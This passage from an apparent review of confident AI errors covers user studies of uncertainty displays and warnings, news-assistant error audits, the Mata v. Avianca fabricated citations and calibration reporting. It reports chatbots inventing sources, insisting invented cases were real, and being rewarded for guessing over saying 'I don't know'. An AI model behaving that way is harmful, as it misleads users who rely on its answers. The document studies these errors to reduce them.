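*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested such lists in a randomized trial. Participants identified everyday objects photographed from awkward angles, emotions in Reddit comments, or the type of thing named in a Wikipedia sentence. One group had no help, another always saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw conformal lists. The researchers made both kinds of list contain the right answer about equally often, and told participants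 how often that was.

| Task | Model's first choice was right | Three-answer list contained the right answer | Conformal list contained it | Average length of conformal list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

In all three tasks, people were significantly more accurate with conformal lists than with lists of three. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, so the likely reason is that conformal lists are shorter when the model's uncertainty is low. This is one of the few experiments in which better information about uncertainty led to better decisions. The tasks may have helped, since most people can recognize a teapot or an angry comment when given a few options, but few can work out a stranger's income.

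The trial did not include a group that saw one answer with a confidence score, so it doesn't show that lists are better than percentages. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that the effect of these lists compared with other displays of uncertainty remains unclear, and argues that the best way to use a list is not well defined. Someone who sees "4 or 9" doesn't know which the model considers more likely, or how much more. They might choose at random, rely on their own reading of the digit, or pick one that isn't on the list. They could use a calibrated probability directly to decide whether to act.

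All three tasks had 10 or 20 fixed categories. A chatbot that answers in free text has no such list, so people would have to read and compare several complete answers.

### Highlighted words and reasoning steps

A single score can't show which part of a long answer is wrong, but highlighting doubtful words might. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested highlighting with 192 people in four groups of 48. Participants answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. They could open the links in each answer or search the web.

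The first group saw no sign of uncertainty. The second saw a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the answer's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a percentage. The fourth saw the words with the lowest token probabilities highlighted in red.

| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct decisions |
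|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score for the answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Diagram of reasoning steps | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Highlighted words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the uncertainty displays significantly improved people's decisions. Highlighting low-probability words in red significantly increased agreement with the model, by about as much for wrong answers as for right ones, possibly because it made the rest of the text look checked. The highlights may also be in the wrong places, since a word can have a low probability just because several synonyms would fit.

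People who saw the diagram checked the answers less. They opened a link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group without any display, and they searched the web less often. They may have felt that studying the diagram was a form of checking, but all its percentages came from the same model as the answer. They were also less confident in their own answers than people who saw no display, but no more accurate.

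Each format used a different way of estimating uncertainty, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a format from the quality of its estimates. Villavicencio and colleagues chose this design to reflect current practice, and they did not pick answers for which the estimates were good. A better detector of false statements might have made highlighting useful.

Earlier results were more favorable. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the parts of a program that a programmer would probably need to edit helped people finish faster. Those highlights gave people information that mattered for the task. Warren and colleagues also cite a study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more right answers. Highlighting has therefore increased acceptance in one experiment and reduced it in another, so designers can't assume a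 particular design will work without testing it.

### Withholding the answer

None of these experiments had a model decline to answer, but the results from Kim and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how abstention would affect accuracy, if people who receive no answer behave like the group without AI. The table below shows how many questions people would get right, based on the figures for the first-person group and the group without AI.

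| Chance that the model's answer is right | Plain answer | Answer with a first-person hedge | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 63% | 67% | 70% |
| 60% | 73% | 74% | 73% |
| 80% | 82% | 82% | 75% |
| 95% | 90% | 87% | 77% |

By this estimate, withholding the answer is best when its chance of being right is below about 53%, a hedge is best between 53% and 74%, and a plain answer is best above that. The exact thresholds are unreliable, because the underlying differences are small and come from only eight questions. But the order makes sense, because a wrong answer does the most harm to people who could have found the right one, and these participants could search the web and were fairly good at it. For someone with no other source, a hedged answer with a 40% chance of being right would probably be better than nothing.

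The estimate leaves out how people would feel about a chatbot that often declines to answer, because the group without AI didn't know there was a system that could disappoint them. Someone whose chatbot declines may also ask a less cautious one and get the same error without any warning.

### Why a warning also costs right answers

Every display discussed so far either changed people's response to right and wrong answers in the same direction or had no clear effect. High confidence made both more believable, highlighting increased agreement with both, and hedges reduced agreement with both. This is expected when people can't judge the answer themselves, because they can respond only to the warning, and the warning can't separate right answers from wrong ones any better than the model can.

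Even when a model is calibrated, its hedges can lead readers to reject right answers. If it hedges 100 answers that each have a 60% chance of being right, a reader who rejects them all avoids about 40 errors but loses about 60 right answers.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the hedged answers are wrong. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, a first-person hedge raised people's accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 when the AI was right. An impersonal hedge raised it by 15.2 and lowered it by 11.7. For each hedged answer, the average change in accuracy is

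share of wrong answers × gain − share of right answers × loss.

| Share of hedged answers that are wrong | First-person hedge | Impersonal hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the experiment | +2.7 points | +1.8 points |
| 10% | −1.9 points | −9.0 points |

Half of the AI's answers in the experiment were wrong, which is far worse than current models do on most everyday questions. At that error rate, any added distrust helps. If a model is right 90% of the time and hedges at random, the same reactions would leave people worse off. The finding that hedges improve decisions therefore applies to a better model only if it hedges mainly when it is wrong. The experiments on highlighting and the large experiment on labels also used wrong answers about half the time, so the same caution applies to their results.

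More selective signals seem to work better. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a music recommender that signaled its confidence through wording and color. Accurate signals increased trust the most and did not encourage overreliance, although people could still reject good recommendations.

A warning can be more useful if it leads people to evidence that didn't come from the model. First-person hedges led more people to turn to the web, while the diagram of reasoning steps led fewer to do so. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users in May 2025 and found that looking for more information online was among the most common ways of checking an answer, while asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common.

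## What errors in real use show

In most of the experiments on hedges and labels, researchers decided in advance how often the AI would be wrong. Evidence from products in use avoids that problem because the errors are ones the products actually make. Its main weakness is that it can be hard to tell how common confident errors are. To calculate an error rate, researchers need to know how many answers the system gave, and to tell which errors were confident, they need a record of how sure the system seemed.

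### Chatbots and the news

The most careful counts of chatbot errors come from broadcasters. In December 2024 the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. It gave them access to its website, asked them to use BBC articles where possible, and had BBC journalists review the answers, according to Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses*. The journalists found significant issues in 51% of the 362 answers. The Hill's *‘Significant inaccuracies’ found in AI-generated news summaries* reports that 19% of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors.

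The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, then ran a larger version with the BBC, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of the four assistants between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches, and the organizers chose those that most of the broadcasters had covered, regardless of difficulty. Reviewers evaluated 2,709 responses without knowing which assistant had written them, and rated an inaccuracy as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

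Overall, 45% of responses had at least one significant issue. This figure combines several kinds of fault, which the table separates using counts from the study's appendix. The quotations column covers only the 1,053 responses that contained a quotation.

| Assistant | Factual errors | Faulty quotations | Sourcing faults | Any significant issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 20% | 11% | 24% | 36% |
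| Copilot | 18% | 4% | 15% | 37% |
| Gemini | 14% | 20% | 72% | 76% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 11% | 15% | 30% |
| All | 17% | 12% | 31% | 45% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result but the fewest factual errors. Its problem was sourcing, with 42% of its responses lacking a link to a specific page. A claim without a working source may still be true, so reading the 76% as the share of false answers would be a serious mistake. Sourcing faults still matter because they remove the easiest way to catch a confident error. Checking a single response could take even the journalists several hours.

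Many of the factual errors were outdated information. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, and Copilot did so in a response that also gave the date of his death. The share of responses with a significant issue, excluding sourcing issues, depended heavily on the question. It was 9% for the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup and 47% for the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake.

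The test differed from ordinary use. Broadcasters that normally block the assistants from their websites lifted the blocks. Each question began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's material, and the EBU suspects that Gemini often responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to it. People who make no such request may see this fault less often. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, because they compete with the assistants for readers and want regulators to act.

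For the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in the first study to 37% of 237 answers in the second. The share with significant accuracy problems, including quotations, fell only from 31% to 25%. If we treat the answers as independent, the six-point drop could easily be chance in samples of this size, but the fourteen-point drop could not. The comparison is also imperfect because the first study used paid versions of three of the assistants, and the second had fewer questions about developing stories, which are the hardest for assistants.

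### What reviewers recorded about tone

Reviewers did not score overconfidence, so the study does not measure how many wrong answers sounded sure. The evidence comes from their written comments and the broadcasters' own analyses. One BBC reviewer complained that Gemini filled a gap with explanation when the accurate answer was "we don't know". When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that it had happened and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had just spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

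Some of the other examples are not errors of fact. In the toolkit that accompanies the study, Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist define an overconfident tone as one likely to mislead users about how much certainty the facts warrant. Their examples include a statement that Marine Le Pen's situation is a turning point in French politics. A reader might object to a chatbot stating such a judgement in its own voice, but nobody can show that it is false, as they can with the answer about the pope.

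In the EBU study, the assistants declined 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first study. The EBU also cites a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, in which chatbots left 31% of questions unanswered in August 2024 and none a year later. NewsGuard blames this change for a rise in false answers. This explanation fits the argument that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing, but the chatbots also began searching the web during that year, and unreliable pages could have caused some of the increase.

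### Newer tests of chatbots

These results describe products from mid-2025, and all four companies have since changed their models. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still repeated the EBU figures in July 2026. By then, 10% of respondents to an international survey used chatbots for news.

Tests from 2026 used different questions, so they can't show whether the 17% has fallen. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test for which the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. *AI chatbots beat search engines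 at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the test used 30 questions, six chatbots and four search engines. Such questions measure whether a chatbot rejects a false premise, not whether it can give an up-to-date death toll.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of them by hand. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate and that none repeated the central falsehoods on the more sensitive topics. But the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, or a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Some answers also changed from one day to the next. Someone who asks only once can't see that variation, which is one of the better signs that a model is unsure.

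### Invented citations in court

Several assistants in the broadcasters' study produced links to pages that had never existed. Invented sources can also mislead a judge when they appear in a court filing. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material that AI had made up, usually citations. It contained more than 500 cases by November 2025. The count can't be used to calculate an error rate, because the database leaves out invented citations that no court has addressed and nobody knows how many filings were written with the help of AI.

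The best-known decision is *Mata v. Avianca*, which Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan issued in June 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. His lawyers replied with a brief citing decisions that did not exist. Steven Schwartz had done the research with ChatGPT, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without checking the cases. Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find several of the cases, and Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to provide copies. They filed extracts that ChatGPT had also made up.

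Unusually, the court record includes parts of the conversation. When Schwartz asked whether one of the cases was real, ChatGPT confidently repeated its error and answered that it was. It later said that the others were in well-known legal databases. Castel wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they stood by the invented decisions after their opponents and the court questioned them.

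Even this record does not establish that ChatGPT's tone caused the lawyers' mistake. Schwartz testified that he had not believed the program could make up cases. If so, he might have trusted a hedged answer too. He was also testifying before a judge who could punish him, so he had a reason to emphasize how convincing the program had been. And the lawyers did not withdraw the brief even after the opposing side gave them a warning much stronger than any hedge.

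### A sepsis score in a new hospital

Hospitals can provide the missing denominator, because they record what happened to patients whether or not a model predicted it correctly. The Epic Sepsis Model is part of the patient-record software that Epic sells to hundreds of US hospitals. It repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared the scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The table shows the results for an alert threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended.

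| Hospital stays | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| With sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| Without sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. A patient without an alert had a 95% chance of not having sepsis, but 93% of all patients didn't have it, so the lack of an alert added little information. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic's documentation gave 0.76 to 0.83. Wong and colleagues also found that the model was poorly calibrated. The false alarms are not confident errors in the usual sense, because a threshold this low flags many patients who probably don't have sepsis. A very low score for a patient who has sepsis is closer to a confident error.

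A score can lose its calibration in a new hospital just because the disease is rarer there. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients at the first hospital have sepsis, and the model assigns a 50% risk to 40 of them and to 40 patients without sepsis. At the second hospital, only 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. If the model scores patients with and without sepsis as it did before, it will assign a 50% risk to about 20 patients with sepsis and 42 without. The true risk in that group is 32%, even though the AUROC hasn't changed.

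The fall in AUROC has at least two other possible explanations. One is that Epic had defined sepsis differently when it developed the model, so the two figures measure performance on different tasks. Another is that the model had learned to detect doctors' suspicions, because its inputs included orders for antibiotics, which a doctor may place because sepsis already seems likely. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the second explanation on more than 77,000 hospital stays at Michigan. The AUROC was 0.62 when they used only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to about 0.5, no better than chance, when they also left out scores from after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis.

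The result also varied by hospital. Lyons and colleagues (2023) found AUROCs from 0.55 to 0.73 across nine hospitals in one network, so Michigan's figure doesn't represent all of Epic's customers. In October 2022 the medical news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The Michigan figures therefore describe the earlier version.

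### What incident records leave out

The court cases and the sepsis scores involve real users and stakes, which laboratory studies rarely have. They show that an invented citation can get past two lawyers, and that a widely sold model can perform far worse than its documentation suggests. But a growing list of incidents doesn't show that a system is getting worse. Suppose lawyers use AI for 10,000 filings one year, and 2% contain invented citations. The next year they use it for 50,000 filings, and 1% do. The number of such filings rises from 200 to 500, although the error rate has halved.

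Errors are also more likely to be caught in some fields than in others. In court, an opponent has a strong reason to look up each citation, and the judge's decision is public. Nobody has a similar reason to check a chatbot's advice on a diet or a family budget. The large number of legal cases may therefore reflect how well courts catch these errors rather than how often lawyers make them.

Most records also lack the model's confidence at the time. A saved answer preserves the wording but not the token probabilities, and by the time someone investigates, the company may have replaced the model. Sepsis scores are an exception, since hospitals store them. Proof that confidence led someone to rely on an answer is even rarer, because it requires knowing what the same person would have done with a less certain answer. Researchers can estimate this in laboratory experiments by choosing at random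 who sees a hedge. The reviewers in the broadcasters' study were looking for errors and did not act on the answers, so that study can't provide such an estimate.

The 17% rate of factual errors in news answers is not comparable with hallucination rates from benchmarks such as AA-Omniscience. The news assistants could search the web and gave long answers, and journalists judged whether any part could mislead. The benchmark tests short answers without web search, and its hallucination rate has a different denominator. A useful comparison would put the same questions to the same version of a model in both settings and record its confidence each time.

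## How confident errors are explained to the public

Most people learn about confident errors from a short explanation, such as an interactive article, a comparison with something familiar, a word like "hallucination" or a line of small print under a chat box. These explanations vary in accuracy, and even an accurate one may not help people spot a wrong answer.

### Redrawing digits and forecasting rain

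Google PAIR's article about digits lets readers turn an eight into a zero or a seven into a nine and watch the classifier's prediction change. Other images gradually turn into things that aren't digits, but the classifier still labels them as digits, so readers discover for themselves that it never outputs "not a digit".

The article attributes the error to the fixed list of categories, which explains why the answer for a shoe is a digit but not why the score is 100%. For more on scores, it refers readers to the article about rain, which doesn't explain the 100% either. Readers could also take 100% to be normal for a shoe, although the average score for pictures of clothing was much lower in the test by Hein and colleagues. The article also makes its remedy, averaging several networks, sound more dependable than it was in the experiments, where networks often made the same mistake.

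A Google PAIR article about rain opens with the question of whether to buy an umbrella when a model gives rain a score of 0.60. Readers sort days into groups by score and adjust the groups until the scores match how often it rained. This exercise teaches calibration well because it shows that people need a record of outcomes before they can read a score as a probability. The article also warns that a constant forecast of 50% can be perfectly calibrated and still useless.

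It wrongly states that a better value on a scoring rule such as the Brier score means better accuracy and better calibration. Suppose it rains on half of all days. A constant forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 and no calibration error. Another model forecasts 90% for days when it rains 80% of the time, and 30% for days when it rains 20% of the time. Its Brier score is better, at 0.17, but its calibration is worse.

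Neither article mentions chatbots, and their lessons don't carry over easily. A chatbot's answer usually lacks the probability that comes with a rain forecast, and the user may never find out whether the answer was right, whereas people know by the next day whether it rained.

### The student who guesses

In OpenAI's summary for general readers, Kalai and colleagues compare a language model to a student taking a multiple-choice test, who might earn a point with a wild guess but earns nothing for leaving the answer blank.

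This comparison explains well why a company might end up with a model that guesses, but it explains less well what happens in a chat, where nobody is grading the answer. Test scores affect the model earlier, when developers train it to score well or choose which version to release. According to the summary, evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but people can easily leave this out when they retell the story. The comparison also leaves out tone, since a student who ticks a box doesn't sound sure or unsure.

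A bigger problem with comparing models to students who guess on exams is that students usually know when they are guessing. Some model errors resemble these guesses because the answer's computed score is low, even though its wording is firm. But a model can also give the same wrong answer every time with a high score, for example, because it learned a popular misconception from its training text. This is like a student who misremembers a date and writes it down with full conviction, so no change to the marking would persuade her to leave the question blank.

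The exam story therefore makes penalizing wrong answers sound like a sufficient remedy, but models still guessed too often when researchers told them about the penalties. Adding the student who misremembers would make the comparison more accurate and only slightly longer.

### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

In psychology, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) accepts that the word captures how realistic the false output seems, but warns against taking it literally, because a language model has no experience that could go wrong. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of definitions, found little agreement on what the word covers. OpenAI's summary uses two definitions: a confident answer that isn't true, and a plausible but false statement. A wrong answer that begins with "probably" fits the second better than the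 first.

Confabulation is the medical term for false memories that a patient produces without intending to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) gives some reasons why people have come to prefer the term to "hallucination": it doesn't imply that a model has senses, it is more considerate towards people with mental illness, and it signals no malice. It also seems to better describe a model that fills a gap with an invented birthday. However, it still compares the model to a human mind and is still the name of a symptom.

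Some researchers use "confabulation" more narrowly, for a mismatch between a model's output and what its internal activity indicates about the truth. That would cover a confident answer given when the internal activity indicates uncertainty, but not a falsehood the model has thoroughly learned.

In 2024, Hicks, Humphries and Slater proposed calling the output of language models bullshit, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains as discourse produced without concern for whether it is true. The idea comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while a student bluffing about a book she hasn't read doesn't care whether what she says is true. Hicks and colleagues object that "hallucination" suggests a malfunction, even though a model produces true and false statements by the same process. They also think the word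 encourages the wrong fixes, because it implies that the model misperceived something and needs better inputs.

*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* replies that Frankfurt's concept doesn't apply to a system that isn't an agent. Hicks and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection by separating "soft" bullshit, which needs only indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which needs an intention to mislead people about what one is doing. But calling a program indifferent still describes it in psychological terms. Gunkel and Coghlan make a similar point, according to *Hallucinating with AI* (2025). They accept metaphors but consider "hallucinate" and "confabulate" more apt than "bullshit".

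The argument about indifference also fits base models better than current chatbots. Developers now often reward right answers during post-training, and models' computed scores carry some information about which answers are right. "Trained only to sound convincing" is therefore no longer accurate, though whether this amounts to a concern for truth is a philosophical question. The word also applies to right answers as much as wrong ones, so it can't help anyone decide which answers to check.

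Mills and Angell suggest the term "AI mirage", which moves attention from the model to the person who sees something that isn't there. The term seems to fit confident errors best, since much of their harm comes from what a reader infers. But it would be an odd name for a digit classifier's mistake, and few people would understand it without an explanation.

There is little direct evidence on whether the choice of term affects the public. The overview of metaphors cites work showing that phrases like "the model's reasoning" have led even experts to overestimate AI systems, but that work concerns a different word. Claims that a term misleads the public remain predictions until a study gives people the same explanation with only the term changed and counts how many right and wrong answers they accept.

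### General warnings

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish three things a warning might change: whether people suspect an answer, whether they check it, and whether they rely on it. They conclude from their review that general warnings are among the easiest measures to introduce but have the weakest and most mixed effects.

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested the familiar warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." in a trial with 186 medical students and found no measurable effect. Students read three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After they chose one, a message attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The estimate is imprecise enough that the warning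 could have more than halved or more than doubled the odds of a change. Students also seldom followed the advice even without the warning, which left less room for it to have an effect. Because the cases were written to fit both diagnoses, the trial can't show whether the warning improved anyone's judgement.

The best evidence for a warning comes from *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), in which 419 people rated the accuracy of true and false answers from GPT-3.5 on a five-point scale. Half of them saw a note with every answer saying that it might contain inaccurate information.

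| Type of answer | Rating without the warning | Rating with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Slightly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Very false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered the ratings of false answers and left those of true answers almost unchanged, so people became slightly better at telling them apart. However, the researchers had instructed the model to invent the false answers, so these were not ordinary errors. Some were outlandish, such as the claim that space agencies were hiding the Sun's real color, a brilliant neon green. A reader who already half doubts such an answer may need only a slight warning to rate it lower.

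Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested a more detailed warning in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. Participants read a plausible but misleading article in favor of trickle-down economics, which ChatGPT had written on request. Some first read the warning, which explained why AI tools produce biased or invented claims. In two experiments with 1,223 people in total, the warning lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence on their views. ChatGPT's own disclaimer, which the team tested in the first experiment, affected neither.

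In the second experiment, a correction after the article did reduce its influence. The correction said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and described the main criticisms of the theory. Only the passage and the correction together made people's views statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had never read the article. Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers who were merely suspicious didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong.

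Telling people to be skeptical of AI advice can make them perform worse. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), participants classified images with AI advice that got worse during the experiment. Some were asked to stay skeptical and review each piece of advice. According to TRR 318, the research center behind the study, this instruction did not improve performance and tended to worsen it.

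Warning people that an AI system can be wrong may reduce how many of its mistakes they learn, even if it hardly changes how they use its advice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, people classified patterns of dark and light cells with help from a simulated AI system that was wrong about one kind of pattern. On that kind of pattern, people who had been warned about the risk of error made mistakes 32% of the time, compared with 35% for those who hadn't been warned and 4% for those who worked without AI. After the help stopped, the error rates were 15% for people who had been warned and 24% for those who hadn't.

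### Lessons and experience

A lesson can offer more than a warning, especially if it includes practice. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop at a French school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models work and fail, then practiced judging and improving a chatbot's answers. Two days later, they solved science problems with a chatbot, using suggested prompts that sometimes left out important information.

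Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for those who had not. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other group. Both groups accepted the good prompts about equally often, so the workshop seems to have made pupils more selective and not just more suspicious. Their final answers were also modestly better. However, classes were assigned to the workshop by timetable rather than at random, and 27 pupils who took it missed the test. The workshop also didn't teach pupils to check facts against other sources, which confident errors usually require.

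Other lessons teach people what to ask. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed Australian adults without a university education a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Both groups then said they were less willing to ask it high-risk questions, but not low-risk ones. This caution is sensible because it doesn't depend on recognizing a wrong answer, though the study measured only what people said they intended to do.

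People may learn more from watching a system fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI tool for making diagrams, with an error rate of 10%, 30% or 50%. People used it less after seeing more errors. The researchers expected errors on easy tasks to put people off more than errors on hard ones, but found no significant difference. Using a less reliable tool less often is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people learned which diagrams to distrust. In the betting game by Dhuliawala and colleagues, mistakes on one topic also lowered trust on another.

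### Better judgement or more distrust

To tell these apart, researchers need to count how often people follow right advice as well as wrong advice. If both rates fall by the same amount, people have only become more distrustful.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a reminder to verify the answer, among other measures, with 400 people. Participants solved two logic puzzles and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a text about how ChatGPT works and fails, which took students about four minutes to read. The 36 Estonian students then decided whether to use ChatGPT's answers to eight mathematics puzzles. Half of the answers were wrong.

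| Message and task | Followed right advice, without and with the message | Followed wrong advice, without and with the message | Difference between right and wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder, logic puzzles | 66%, 71% | 56%, 44% | 10 points, then 27 |
| Reminder, jars | 80%, 74% | 61%, 53% | 19 points, then 21 |
| Text about ChatGPT, mathematics puzzles | 81%, 63% | 56%, 49% | 25 points, then 14 |

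(For the jars, "right" advice is advice that would have improved the person's estimate, and following it means moving more than halfway towards it. The figures from Bo and colleagues leave out cases where the person already agreed with the advice.)

The reminder made people more selective on the logic puzzles but not on the jars. The text about ChatGPT mainly made students reject right answers. They also accepted slightly fewer wrong answers, but that drop was not statistically significant. Neither study is conclusive. Puppart and Aru had very few students, and the improvement on the logic puzzles was the only significant one among twelve such comparisons, so it may have been due to chance.

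A general message doesn't show which answer is wrong, so if people get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, the improvement has to come from their own checking. That may be why the reminder worked better on a logic puzzle, which contains everything needed to find the error, than on a photograph of a jar. It would also explain why people saw through a neon-green Sun but not an argument about tax. The mathematics puzzles are a counterexample, since students could have checked those too, so this explanation is tentative.

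Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which telling people where a system fails helped them detect errors and rely on AI more appropriately across three kinds of task. They consider the approach promising but the evidence limited. Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for this information. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) asks what 85% accuracy on a well-known test would mean to an everyday user, and recommends simple summaries of expected performance.

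### A short explanation for a lay reader

An explanation based on this evidence should say where errors are likely and avoid suggesting that every answer is suspect. It can also do without the disputed words. One version might read:

> An AI system can be wrong and give no sign of it. A program that reads handwritten digits has to pick a digit, even if the picture shows a shoe. It may report 99% confidence, because that number compares the digits with each other and does not measure whether the picture shows a digit. A chatbot first learned to write by predicting text, so when it lacks a fact, it can produce an invented date or reference as smoothly as a real one. Companies often test chatbots in ways that reward lucky guesses and give no credit for "I don't know". Many answers are still right, but a confident tone is weak evidence that a particular answer is. If asked whether it is sure,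 the chatbot may repeat the mistake. Quotations, references and recent events need the most care. If a mistake would matter, it is best to check a source other than the chatbot.

To find out whether this message helps, researchers would need to give it the same kind of test as the other messages and count the right answers that people reject. The table gives the basis for each sentence.

| Sentence | What it rests on |
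|---|---|
| 1. No sign of error | In *Wrong with Confidence*, most wrong answers contained no hedge. |
| 2. The shoe | The classifier has no output for "not a digit". |
| 3. 99% confidence | Softmax uses only the differences between raw outputs. The sentence says "may" because many pictures of clothing got much lower scores. |
| 4. Predicting text | This is how developers train a base model. "First" leaves room for post-training. |
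| 5. Invented facts | Kalai and colleagues proved that base models should make errors on facts without a pattern, and ChatGPT invented the court decisions in *Mata v. Avianca*. |
| 6. Lucky guesses | Most of the tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give no credit for abstaining. The sentence doesn't say how many errors this causes, because nobody has measured that. |
| 7. Tone | Most of the chatbots' news answers had no significant factual errors. In *Wrong with Confidence*, wording was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. |
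| 8. Asking again | ChatGPT told Mata's lawyer that an invented case was real. One case supports "may", not "will". |
| 9. Where to take care | Courts have recorded hundreds of filings with invented material, and the broadcasters found faulty quotations and outdated news. |
| 10. Another source | In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who could search the web but saw no AI answers did better than those who saw unhedged answers, half of which were wrong. |

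## How miscalibration is reported to engineers and corrected

Someone who reads a general warning about AI can only decide whether to check an answer, but an engineering or design team can also adjust the model's confidence scores, pass doubtful cases to a person or stop the model from handling certain inputs. To choose among these, the team needs to know which kind of confidence the testers measured, how many cases they used, how often the answers were right at each level of confidence, and whether that differed between kinds of input. A report that gives only accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) can make a model look good even if it does badly on some kinds of input.

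### How one average hides opposite errors

Suppose a company uses a model to read the amounts on expense forms. Half are printed and half are handwritten, and the model gives every answer 80% confidence. It is right on 90% of the printed forms and 70% of the handwritten ones. Overall it is right 80% of the time, so its overconfidence and ECE are both zero. But it is underconfident by 10 points on printed forms and overconfident by 10 points on handwritten ones. An employee who handles only handwritten forms will see, on average, three errors in every ten answers, not the two that 80% confidence implies.

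The usual ECE misses this because it groups answers only by their confidence. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, define a measure that depends on the input x instead:

δ(x) = chance that the answer to x is right − confidence in that answer.

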